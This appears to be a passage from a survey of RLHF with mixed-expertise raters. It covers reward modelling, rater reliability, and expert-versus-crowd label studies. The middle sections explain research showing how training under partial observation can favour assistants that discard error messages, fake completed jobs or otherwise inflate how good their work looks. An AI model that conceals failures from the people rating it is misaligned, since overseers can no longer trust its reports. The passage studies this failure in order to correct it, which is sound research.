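*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the warning that a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, but cautions that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a practically endless range of responses and changes while the developer collects labels. The theorem is therefore best read as a description of what pooling tends towards.

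Labels also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and makes everyone else 1 point worse off, mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of labels go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method working from such comparisons alone can always recover the average benefit. They also showed that the usual method ranks responses correctly when the variation caused by hidden context is independent for each response and follows the same distribution for all of them. Random mistakes come much closer to meeting that condition than a shared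 taste for confident prose does.

### Giving each response a range of scores

The remedy Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores in place of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss for a label that prefers A to B is

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

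where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part that σ plays in the Bradley–Terry loss. A response that different raters judge very differently can then get a large s. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and learns a probability for each. In both, a summary figure called r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves and not from hidden context.

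They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without giving the reward model any indication of which question the raters had answered. For the first version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected that the pool contained two standards.

They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on helpfulness labels, 3.7% when trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% when trained on both. The fixed-step version initially did worse than the ordinary model trained on both, at 32.1%. Ranking responses by the lowest 1% of their distributions reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was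 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These results cover only reward models, since the researchers did not train policies on them.

Pessimism works here because a good response should be acceptable by both standards. It is less promising when experts are pooled with hurried raters, because it would also penalize a correct but plain answer that the hurried raters dislike. A wide distribution does not show which group is right.

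### Experts in different subjects

The experts so far have known everything the developer asks about. A pharmacist who can judge a question about warfarin may be no better than anyone else on contract law. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, wrote this into the formula for a rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( c · (r(A) − r(B)) )

Here c is a given rater's reliability on a given pair. A large c means the rater almost always picks the better response, and c = 0 means the rater picks at random. The expertise problem is to decide which rater should judge which pair when nobody knows the values of c.

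Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns physical control tasks from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They used four simulated raters, each reliable in a different part of the task. A simulated walker finished training with an average reward of 259 when PEBBLE picked raters at random, and 890 when it used the most reliable rater for each pair of clips. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756, but results varied so much between the five runs of each method that only the walking result is convincing.

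Some comparisons fell between the four raters' areas of expertise, so even the best available rater was unreliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by pairing similar clips. This raised the walker's reward to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing reward to 580, possibly because comparing similar clips provides less information. A compromise that also favoured clips whose value the reward model estimated with less certainty did well on both tasks.

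The walker's large gain shows the potential of better assignment, but a developer could not expect the same gain today because the researchers gave the algorithm each rater's true reliability. Their raters were also never less accurate than a coin flip, yet random error alone was enough to ruin the walker's training when labels were limited.

### Estimating whom to trust

If c is unknown, one option is to estimate it from the labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a single trust weight that replaces c on every pair and can be negative. Training adjusts the weights and the reward model together. A rater's weight rises if their labels match the reward model's current scores, moves towards zero if their labels are unrelated to those scores, and becomes negative if they keep choosing the lower-scoring option, so that their vote for B counts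 as evidence for A.

The simulated raters included some who were reliable, some who guessed and some who were adversarial, meaning they systematically favoured the worse option. With three reliable raters and one adversarial one, a simulated robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when training used the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. A consistently wrong rater can be more useful than a guesser. On the walking task with 500 comparisons, training with two reliable raters and three guessers scored 263, and replacing one guesser with an adversarial rater raised the score to 533.

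The method can fit the same labels equally well with opposite conclusions about which answer is better. In the worked example, a true gap of +2.20, with a weight of 1 for experts and −0.39 for hurried raters, leads experts to choose A 90% of the time and hurried raters 30%. A gap of −2.20 with the signs of both weights reversed produces the same percentages but ranks the wrong answer higher.

Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by starting all raters with equal weight and all responses with equal scores, so the majority sets the direction. In simulations with ten raters, this method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, but settled on the reverse when adversaries were the majority. If our 80% of hurried raters tended to be wrong on everything, the method would treat their ratings as reliable and invert the experts' ratings.

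Hurried raters would more likely judge easy questions well and hard ones badly. Thousands of sound judgments about holiday plans would then give them a high weight, which would also apply to their judgments about drug interactions. Hosseini and colleagues leave reliability that varies by question to future work.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine estimates of rater reliability with DPO. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference (A, B or a tie) and estimate how often each rater gives each verdict under each true preference. They alternate between inferring the true preferences from the raters' estimated reliability and re-estimating reliability from the inferred preferences. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, but even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the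 weight of a unanimous one. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

### When the labels cannot identify the experts

To use any of these weights, the developer must record who gave each label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that without rater identities, infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same pooled preferences. Our 42% could come from two experts and eight hurried raters, or from ten people who each choose A 42% of the time.

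Halpern and colleagues train several reward functions whose votes match the raters' split on each pair, rather than trying to recover the mixture. They prove that a small set can do this approximately. About 42% of the votes would then go to A, which preserves the minority view. That is attractive when raters differ in taste or values, but on a question about drug interactions, the wrong answer would get about the same share of votes as it got from the raters.

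Raters also need to label some of the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the scores and weights, apart from scale and sign, when a chain of shared comparisons links every rater to every other. Their method still worked in robot experiments where each rater labeled separate pairs, probably because one reward model scored all the clips, but they say the proof does not cover this case. Huang and colleagues' method needs several labels on the same pair. Extra labels cost money, and the InstructGPT and summarization teams mostly bought one per comparison.

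Even when raters are identified and label the same comparisons, agreement is a poor measure of skill. On the original pair, the pool's majority favours B. Hurried raters match that majority 70% of the time and experts 10%, so anyone who ranks raters by agreement with the pool will discard the experts. Two experts agree with each other 82% of the time, compared with 58% for two hurried raters, but this doesn't reliably identify experts, because a small group with a shared misconception would agree just as often.

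Developers need information beyond the labels to tell which raters to trust. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests having people compare responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, while careless ones should choose each about equally often. This can identify raters who choose at random without comparing their answers with other raters'. But a careful reader who has never heard of warfarin would also pass the test. To identify the pharmacists, a developer needs some pairs about drugs whose right answer comes from an independent source, such as a drug-interaction reference.

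## What theory predicts when raters cannot see everything

Even pharmacists could give bad labels if the developer doesn't show them the message in which the user mentions warfarin. The usual mathematical case for RLHF assumes that raters see everything that matters. If they do, and if they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and judge enough pairs, their labels determine the value of every outcome up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what goes wrong when raters see only part of what happened.

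The problem grows as language models do more work out of sight. Someone using an assistant that searches the web can read its answer but often cannot see the pages it drew on, and raters may not have time to check everything an assistant did on a long task.

### From a record to a label

In the model that Lang and colleagues use, a label comes about in five steps.

1. The policy acts, and some course of events s follows. It has a true value G(s), which is the value the rater would give it with full information.
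2. The rater sees only a record o, such as a log or the last message of a conversation. Different courses of events can leave the same record.
3. The rater forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each course of events that might lie behind the record.
4. The rater averages over those possibilities to get the record's believed value, Σ B(s | o) · G(s).
5. Given two records, the rater prefers the first with probability σ(c · (believed value of the first − believed value of the second)), where c again stands for the rater's reliability.

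Suppose a pharmacist sees only the question about ibuprofen and puts the chance that this user takes a blood thinner at 2%. With invented values, a friendly yes is worth 1 to an ordinary user and −10 to one on warfarin, while a warning is worth 0.5 and 1. The believed values are

friendly yes: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78

warning: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

The pharmacist reasons correctly and will tend to choose the friendly yes, but for the user who asked, the true values are −10 and 1.

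Ordinary RLHF skips the third and fourth steps. It treats the label as a judgment of what actually happened, so the reward it learns for a course of events is the believed value of the record those events leave. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, a policy is optimal under this reward if it maximizes average believed value. The proof assumes that a given course of events always leaves the same record. They argue that DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

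### Too much credit and too little

Raters can give a course of events too much credit or too little. Writing G_obs(s) for the believed value of the record that s leaves, the two errors are

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At least one of them is zero for any course of events. Averaging over everything a policy π does, and writing J for average true value and J_obs for average believed value, gives

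J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

A policy's believed value (how good it looks) therefore equals its true value plus its overestimation minus its underestimation. So a policy can look better by doing better work, by getting more credit it doesn't deserve, or by losing less of the credit it deserves.

Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it leads to more overestimation by raters than the reference does and also has a higher believed value. It shows overjustification if it leads to less underestimation but also has a lower true value. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Spending the full hour on the details of the work would leave the advisor better informed but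 the student worse off.

Their main theorem compares the policy that scores highest under RLHF with the policy that is truly best. If the RLHF policy is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy is not optimal under RLHF, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same conditions apply as before: each course of events produces a fixed record, raters choose by the value they believe each option has, comparisons are unlimited, and training reaches the optimum.

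The proof starts from the fact that the policy RLHF prefers has a higher believed value and a lower true value than the truly best policy. The gain in believed value plus the loss in true value is therefore positive. By the equation above, this sum equals the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. A rise in overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation meets the definition of overjustification.

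Neither definition refers to the policy's goals or knowledge. If raters read a short log as a good sign, a policy that happens to write shorter logs after a failure will get better labels for those failures, and training will then make short logs more common. This can happen without any plan to mislead anyone. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive because they define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth. Other researchers require an intention to deceive, and by their standard "inflation" alone would be the safer word.

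### Two small examples

Suppose an open policy succeeds 60% of the time, and raters can see how each attempt went, so they judge it accurately. A concealing policy succeeds only 50% of the time but leaves the same tidy record every time, which raters take to mean a 90% chance of success. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, raters value the open policy at 0.6 and the concealing policy at 0.9, so training selects the worse policy. The concealing policy would have no advantage if raters took the tidy record to mean a 60% chance of success or less.

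In the opposite case, one policy succeeds 60% of the time, for a true value of 0.6, but leaves so little record of its work that raters estimate its chance of success at 40%. A second policy does the same work but also proves what it did, for instance by making the user read a long report, which lowers its true value to 0.5. Raters judge the second policy accurately and so rate it above the first. Training therefore selects it, although users would be better off with the first.

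| Policy | True value | Believed value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Concealing | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Quiet | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Proving | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Raters value every attempt by the concealing policy at 0.9 because its successes and failures leave the same record. This underestimates each success, worth 1, by 0.1 and overestimates each failure, worth 0, by 0.9. Half of the attempts succeed, so the underestimation averages 0.05 over all attempts and the overestimation averages 0.45. The difference, 0.40, is the gap between the policy's believed value of 0.9 and its true value of 0.5.

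In the second case, raters judge the trained policy accurately, so checking whether they overrate it would not reveal overjustification. Nor can a policy's quality be inferred from whether raters overrate or underrate it. Lang and colleagues constructed cases in which raters overrate a truly optimal policy and others in which they underrate a suboptimal one.

### An assistant that hides its errors

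In Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. In one, installing a graphics driver earns 1 point, and also installing the CUDA package earns 10 more. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another point because the user would rather know. The assistant can log everything or add a short piece of code that discards error messages.

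If half of all attempts succeed, logging everything is worth 3.5 points on average and discarding errors is worth 3. When a log confirms the driver but doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may never have tried to install it, for a total of 1, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. The rater therefore believes that discarding errors is worth 4.5 on average, so training selects it.

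Honest logging would score higher than hiding failures only if raters put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion that strong can also favor a worse action. If only one attempt in ten would succeed, the assistant should install the driver and stop, for a value of 1. Raters who are 90% sure that silence hides a failure value this at −4.4. They would rate the assistant higher for openly attempting another installation that will probably fail, because they could see that it was hiding nothing. That attempt has both a true and a believed value of −2.5.

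In the second example, the ordinary way to install the NumPy package logs only errors, so a success leaves the same log as no attempt. A longer log would confirm the success but is worth 1 point less to the user. If half of all attempts succeed, raters who think a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success teach the assistant not to try. Raters who think the chance is lower teach it to produce the long log. Neither group teaches it the best policy, which is to install NumPy the ordinary way.

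Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices and calculating the best policy for each. Behaviour changed at the predicted level of suspicion throughout the CUDA example and in all but four of the NumPy settings they tried. These runs confirm the algebra, but the simulated rater was built to follow the model, and the environment had only a handful of possible events. The runs do not show how often real raters hold such beliefs.

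### Recovering the true reward

A developer who knew what raters believed about the steps they couldn't see could account for those steps in training. The developer would fit the reward model so that its values, averaged over what the rater believes may have happened, predict the rater's choices, rather than fitting the labels to what actually happened. Lang and colleagues proved exactly how much of the reward function this method can recover.

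Labels determine the believed value of each record, up to a constant. Two rewards that give every record the same believed value would produce identical labels, so no amount of data could distinguish them. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the reward that leave all believed values the same. If every change to the reward alters at least one believed value, the labels determine the true value of every course of events, again up to a constant.

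In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors. If raters think the two cases equally likely, their labels determine only the average of the two values. Both successes could be worth 11 points, or success could be worth 1 point when errors would have been logged and 21 when they would have been discarded. Both possibilities fit the labels perfectly, but the second would teach the assistant to discard errors.

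The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a quiet success and no attempt leave the same log. A job's value there is the sum of its stages' values, and the other logs reveal enough about those stages to work out the rest.

The researchers tried this correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy. Accounting for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in both NumPy settings, as the theory predicted, and in one of the two CUDA settings, though the researchers attributed the CUDA success to luck. It failed in the other CUDA setting because of the ambiguity. They also constructed a case in which some rewards compatible with the labels lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would. A correct model of the rater therefore doesn't guarantee improvement unless the developer can also choose safely among the compatible rewards.

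### From whole events to features

Raters reading a long log do not assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code runs or how scary a story is. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by that feature's worth. The rater's verdict is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the rater believes the features have.

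In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. A developer who knew this could treat the approval as a reward for grasping, which the raters thought they saw, rather than for the hand's actual position.

Lang and Forré's example about code shows what such a correction requires. A rater scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because none of the four looked insecure to the rater, the scores contain no information about how bad a flaw is, and a reward that adds points for security flaws fits the scores as well as the true one. If the rater also scores a fifth piece and notices a flaw in it, the developer can solve for the value of every feature, including security, even though the rater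 still misses the flaw in the earlier piece.

In general, recovery is possible if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed were present in some record. So raters can miss some instances of a fault, as long as they recognize that kind of fault in other cases and the developer knows when they recognize it and when they miss it. Outside knowledge can also fill some gaps. For example, if the developer knows that raters don't care whether a robot approaches a button from above or below, a camera angle that hides this difference may do no harm.

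The developer still has to know the rater's beliefs, but Lang and Forré proved that a substitute for the correct model of those beliefs can be enough. The substitute must be able to represent every combination of true values and judgments that the correct model can, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using a capable language model's internal representations as the features. To imitate a rater's blind spots, a developer might instruct the model to read like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it.

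Their suggestion is simplest when the relevant information is missing from what raters see, so that even a much more capable reader could not find it. The developer would then train the reward model only on what raters saw and later let it score the full events. In the warfarin case, if the pharmacist sees only the last message, a reward model trained on the whole conversation will learn that a mention of warfarin makes no difference. A reward model trained only on the last message might learn from other cases, where the danger was visible, that dangerous advice is bad, and then recognize the danger when it gets the whole conversation. This works only if the training data contains such cases and the reward model generalizes from them. The formal guarantee is also weaker with comparisons than with the numerical scores that Lang and Forré assume in most of their theory.

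### How much the assumptions matter

Ordinary RLHF can go wrong whether or not the developer knows what raters believe, but the proposed repair requires that knowledge. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered reward, provided the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity about the reward. The size of the effect depends on the problem, and a slight error can matter much more when the records barely distinguish the possible rewards. The theory also assumes a single rater with fixed values, but beliefs differ between people. With a mixed pool, the developer would need to know who gave each label and what that person believed.

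Raters' beliefs can change during a project. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods that account for human error mostly treat how a person chooses as fixed. A rater who has been misled by a few empty logs will trust the next one less, and in the CUDA example that shift could replace deceptive inflation with overjustification. Labels from before and after the change would then imply different rewards for the same record.

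The choice rule is also an idealization, because it assumes that raters weigh every possibility by its probability and make only random errors. Lang and colleagues call this optimistic and expect real raters to do at least as badly as the rule predicts. That seems likely for raters who are short of time, and trained models have misled such raters in experiments, but it is a judgment rather than a theorem. Real raters might do better in some cases, for example by marking down any answer they can't check.

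A better choice rule would not always help. Suppose an assistant can refuse a job, fake it or do it properly. Faking always leaves the record of a finished job. Doing the job properly usually leaves that record too, but it sometimes fails and leaves the same record as a refusal. If raters prefer the record of a finished job, faking earns the most reward. If they prefer the record of a refusal, refusing earns the most. Doing the job properly never earns more than both alternatives, however raters choose between the two records. Lang and colleagues proved this with an abstract version of the situation.

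The prediction assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so it is more extreme than the result of a real training run would be. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far a policy can exploit a difference in believed value. If the choice between the open and concealing policies is a single decision, and both are equally likely at the start, the believed advantage of 0.3 raises the share of concealment to about 57% when the penalty weight β is 1 and to 95% when β is 0.1. More labels would not help, because the error is systematic.

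### When subject knowledge helps

In this model, expertise can change what a rater concludes from a record, but it can't add information to the record. The missed security flaw in Lang and Forré was visible to the rater, so a security specialist might have caught it. If the assistant had instead discarded the error message, neither a specialist nor a novice would have seen it.

An expert may still make a better guess about what missing output means. Someone who knows how often CUDA installations fail, and how easily an assistant can discard error messages, will be more suspicious when none appears. This suspicion can be enough to stop training from rewarding concealment, but it also lowers the score of an assistant that was right not to try the installation, because the expert can't tell whether an assistant hid a failure or never tried.

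Lang and colleagues found one situation in which good guesses are enough, though they consider it unrealistic. If raters know exactly how a policy behaves and reason perfectly about it, the policy's average believed value equals its average true value, even if they see nothing of the individual attempts. They would know that the concealing policy succeeds half the time and would value its tidy record at 0.5. This requires knowledge of the policy rather than of medicine or software, and raters would have to update that knowledge whenever training changed the policy.

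In the warfarin example, the rater needs to see the earlier message and know what it implies. An experiment that showed pharmacists and laypeople only the last message could find that they choose alike. That result wouldn't show that expertise doesn't matter, because neither group saw the earlier message, which a pharmacist would have known how to use.

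## Experts and non-experts judging the same responses

The most direct way to find out how expertise changes labels is to have experts and non-experts judge the same responses with the same information. Few preference datasets allow this, because developers often discard the record of who gave each label. MultiPref includes that record for its 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. On each comparison, two crowdworkers and two people screened as domain experts marked their preference on a five-point scale.

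### One winner in eleven reversed

Jha (2026), an independent researcher, compared the expert and non-expert pools in *Whose Gold?*, a preprint from August 2026. The two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so on half the dataset the experts' preference depends on the rule for settling splits.

Jha's main analysis avoids any such rule by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The expert and crowdworker pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these. On 9.2% of the 2,885, the pools chose opposite winners (a winner reversal). In the other disagreements, one pool called a tie.

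Jha regards 9.2% as a floor, since comparisons on which both pools are unanimous are probably the easier ones. Across the whole dataset, the reversal rate depends heavily on how splits are counted. If every split counts as a tie, the rate is 2.5%, which is the same roughly 265 comparisons divided by a larger total. If a split goes to response A whenever one of the two raters chose it, the rate is 29.8%, but many of those "reversals" involve a pool whose two raters disagreed.

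The 9.2% may not be entirely an effect of expertise, because Jha does not report how often two unanimous pairs of experts would contradict each other. Results from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions, suggest that this could happen fairly often. Its creators and a group of recruited experts, neither of them crowdworkers, judged some of the same responses. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, their labels differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Hiring a different group of people changes many labels, and differences in knowledge may explain only part of that change.

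### Why the ranking of models did not move

Jha also ranked the six models in MultiPref by their average win rate, first with the experts' labels and then with the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench.

A model's win rate can stay the same when the rater pool changes, even if many individual judgements reverse, because wins lost on some prompts are offset by wins gained on others. In MultiPref, changing pools moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. For two neighbours in the ranking to swap places, the difference between their shifts has to be larger than the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the gaps, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha gives a 38% chance that the pair separated by 0.8 points would swap,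 but it did not.

A longer ranking fits more models into the same range of win rates, so the gaps between them shrink. With ten evenly spaced models the gap would be 2.2 points, and Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change places. With twenty models a change would be almost certain. These probabilities are rough. Jha also puts the chance of any change among the original six at 28%, which is hard to reconcile with a 38% chance for one pair alone. But smaller gaps make a change more likely, whatever the exact figures.

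Reward models train on individual labels, so Jha conjectures that they would inherit the disagreement that the rankings conceal. Jha did not train a reward model to test this. The conjecture could fail if the reversals are random, but it is more likely to hold if they follow a pattern, such as one pool of raters preferring confident answers.

Jha also used the individual labels to test three AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of a person. Developers often check such judges by measuring how often they agree with human raters. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A developer could therefore report higher agreement for the same judge by checking it against crowdworkers instead of experts.

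However, the effect is small compared with the judges' inconsistency. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of comparisons, and the figures above exclude those cases. With all comparisons included, the lean towards the crowd fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but Jha could not check where that data came from.

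### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers used different opening instructions to make a model's answers more or less assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these answers, and the researchers marked the same answers themselves as the expert comparison. The crowdworkers generally caught fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the gap widened as the answers became more assertive, a pattern that a reward model could learn. More complex answers also seemed to contain fewer errors, though this effect was weaker.

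The hypothetical hurried raters who reversed the reward in a mixed pool had the same habit. The study doesn't show that subject knowledge would correct it. Its experts were the researchers, who were presumably looking for errors, so some of the gap between experts and non-experts may come from care and time.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and non-experts can disagree about fiction without either group having missed anything. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models got the same instructions and sample passages. The writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.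 No writer judged their own work. Both groups chose which passage was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, the readers could also see the original.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and repeated the comparison.

| Question | How the AI text was made | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
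|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Instructions and samples | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Better written | Fine-tuning on the author | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closer in style | Instructions and samples | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuning on the author | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. They divide the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one, which amounts to squaring the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that writers picked the AI passage 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human one. (The percentages for fine-tuned text are the paper's own, and the others follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.)

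Before fine-tuning, the two pools disagreed about whether the human or AI passages were better written. The writers' choices placed the AI passages about 1.02 below the human ones on the Bradley–Terry scale, while the general readers' choices placed them 0.30 above. A reward model trained on one pool's choices would have learned to favour the text the other pool rated lower. After fine-tuning, both pools preferred the AI passages, the writers by 0.31 and the general readers by 0.85. The effect of changing raters therefore depended on which responses they were comparing.

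*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same result but should not count as a replication, because its expert judgments are almost certainly the same ones. The two papers have the same ethics approval, the same numbers of writers, authors and passage pairs, and matching figures for agreement among the writers. The later paper reports 131 general readers, and it is unclear whether they are among the 516. It also counts majority votes, which make a preference look stronger. On quality before fine-tuning, the majority of writers favoured the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, although individual writers chose it only about 73% of the time.

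The later paper mainly adds the reasons people gave for their judgments. General readers tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The writers said more about the narrator's point of view and particular images, and they marked passages down for explaining too much.

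General readers agreed with one another barely more than chance would produce. Their kappa for writing quality before fine-tuning was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels with such low agreement can still contain a shared preference. With about 19 general readers judging each pair, a modest lean towards the AI passages was clearly visible, and a reward model would pick it up in the same way.

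It is unclear whether the writers were better judges, because there is no external reference for checking which passage is better. They were comparing work by peers from similar programmes with text whose habits those programmes discourage, so some of their preference for human writing could reflect the taste they were taught. They were also paid much more, at $75 for ten quality comparisons against roughly $15 an hour for the non-experts, so the two groups differed in more than training.

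### Translation, where errors can be counted

A translation can be plainly wrong, which makes it easier to tell whether experts notice real differences in quality. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings of ten sets of human and machine translations for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Crowdworkers and professional translators used the same scale from 0 to 6, and both could scroll through the whole document, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of expertise. The main flaw is that three professionals rated each segment but only one crowdworker did.

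For Chinese to English, professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. Crowdworkers ranked one of those translations seventh, and their top choice was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The other language pair included a human translation that deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it above every machine system, while crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think this supports the view that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

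The crowdworkers' scores were also close together. All ten of their averages for Chinese to English fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so some of the ordering may be due to chance.

A separate group of professionals marked and weighted every error, with 5 points for most major ones and 1 for most minor ones. Human translations had the lowest totals in both language pairs. This supports the professionals' preference in a way that was not possible for the fiction judges, though imperfectly, since the people counting errors were professionals too. The two professional methods also agreed much more on the ranking of systems than on single segments, where the correlation was only about 0.5. As in MultiPref, a stable ranking was weak evidence that individual labels were reliable.

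Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) re-examined a claim that a Microsoft system had matched human translators on Chinese news. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, they changed expertise and context one at a time to separate their effects.

In the first comparison, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, all fluent in both languages, ranked translations of the same 299 sentences. All five saw each Chinese sentence with the ones before and after it. On a scale calculated from the rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 above the best machine translation. The researchers put it only 0.38 above, which was not statistically significant.

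The professionals' judgments also depended on how much of the text they saw. When they judged accuracy on isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, with the rest ties. With whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37.0% of the time and the human one 52.0%. Whole articles can reveal inconsistencies between sentences. In one article, the machine translation called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot tell that the names don't match, however good their Chinese is.

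So both conditions matter, at least for translation. Läubli and colleagues didn't test non-experts with and without the full article, so their study can't show whether context helps experts more than non-experts. But Freitag and colleagues' crowdworkers had the whole document and still ranked the systems differently from professionals.

The size of the expertise effect varies a good deal. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) compared translators with non-translators who saw the same context, in three language pairs. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language. The groups clearly disagreed only for German to English, where both translators preferred the human translation to the machine's (by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%) and the only non-translator preferred the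 machine's (by 66% to 19%). For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation. For English to German, neither group had a significant preference, and the two translators leaned in opposite directions.

### Why experts are not an answer key

Researchers often treat expert labels as the truth and measure everyone else against them. One reason to be cautious about this is that the two experts disagreed on half of MultiPref.

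*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, attentive non-experts, crowdworkers and AI models classified texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the AI models classified alike, but 60% of the time on texts that the models classified differently, where a developer would most want experts' help. Across three datasets, the attentive non-experts differed from the original expert labels no more than they differed from one another.

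Experts with too much to check can make mistakes even on questions that have a right answer. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts verify claims in AI-written research reports, and hid among them some claims with known answers, including real sentences altered to contain an error. The study concluded that unassisted experts were unreliable at verifying claims in these reports.

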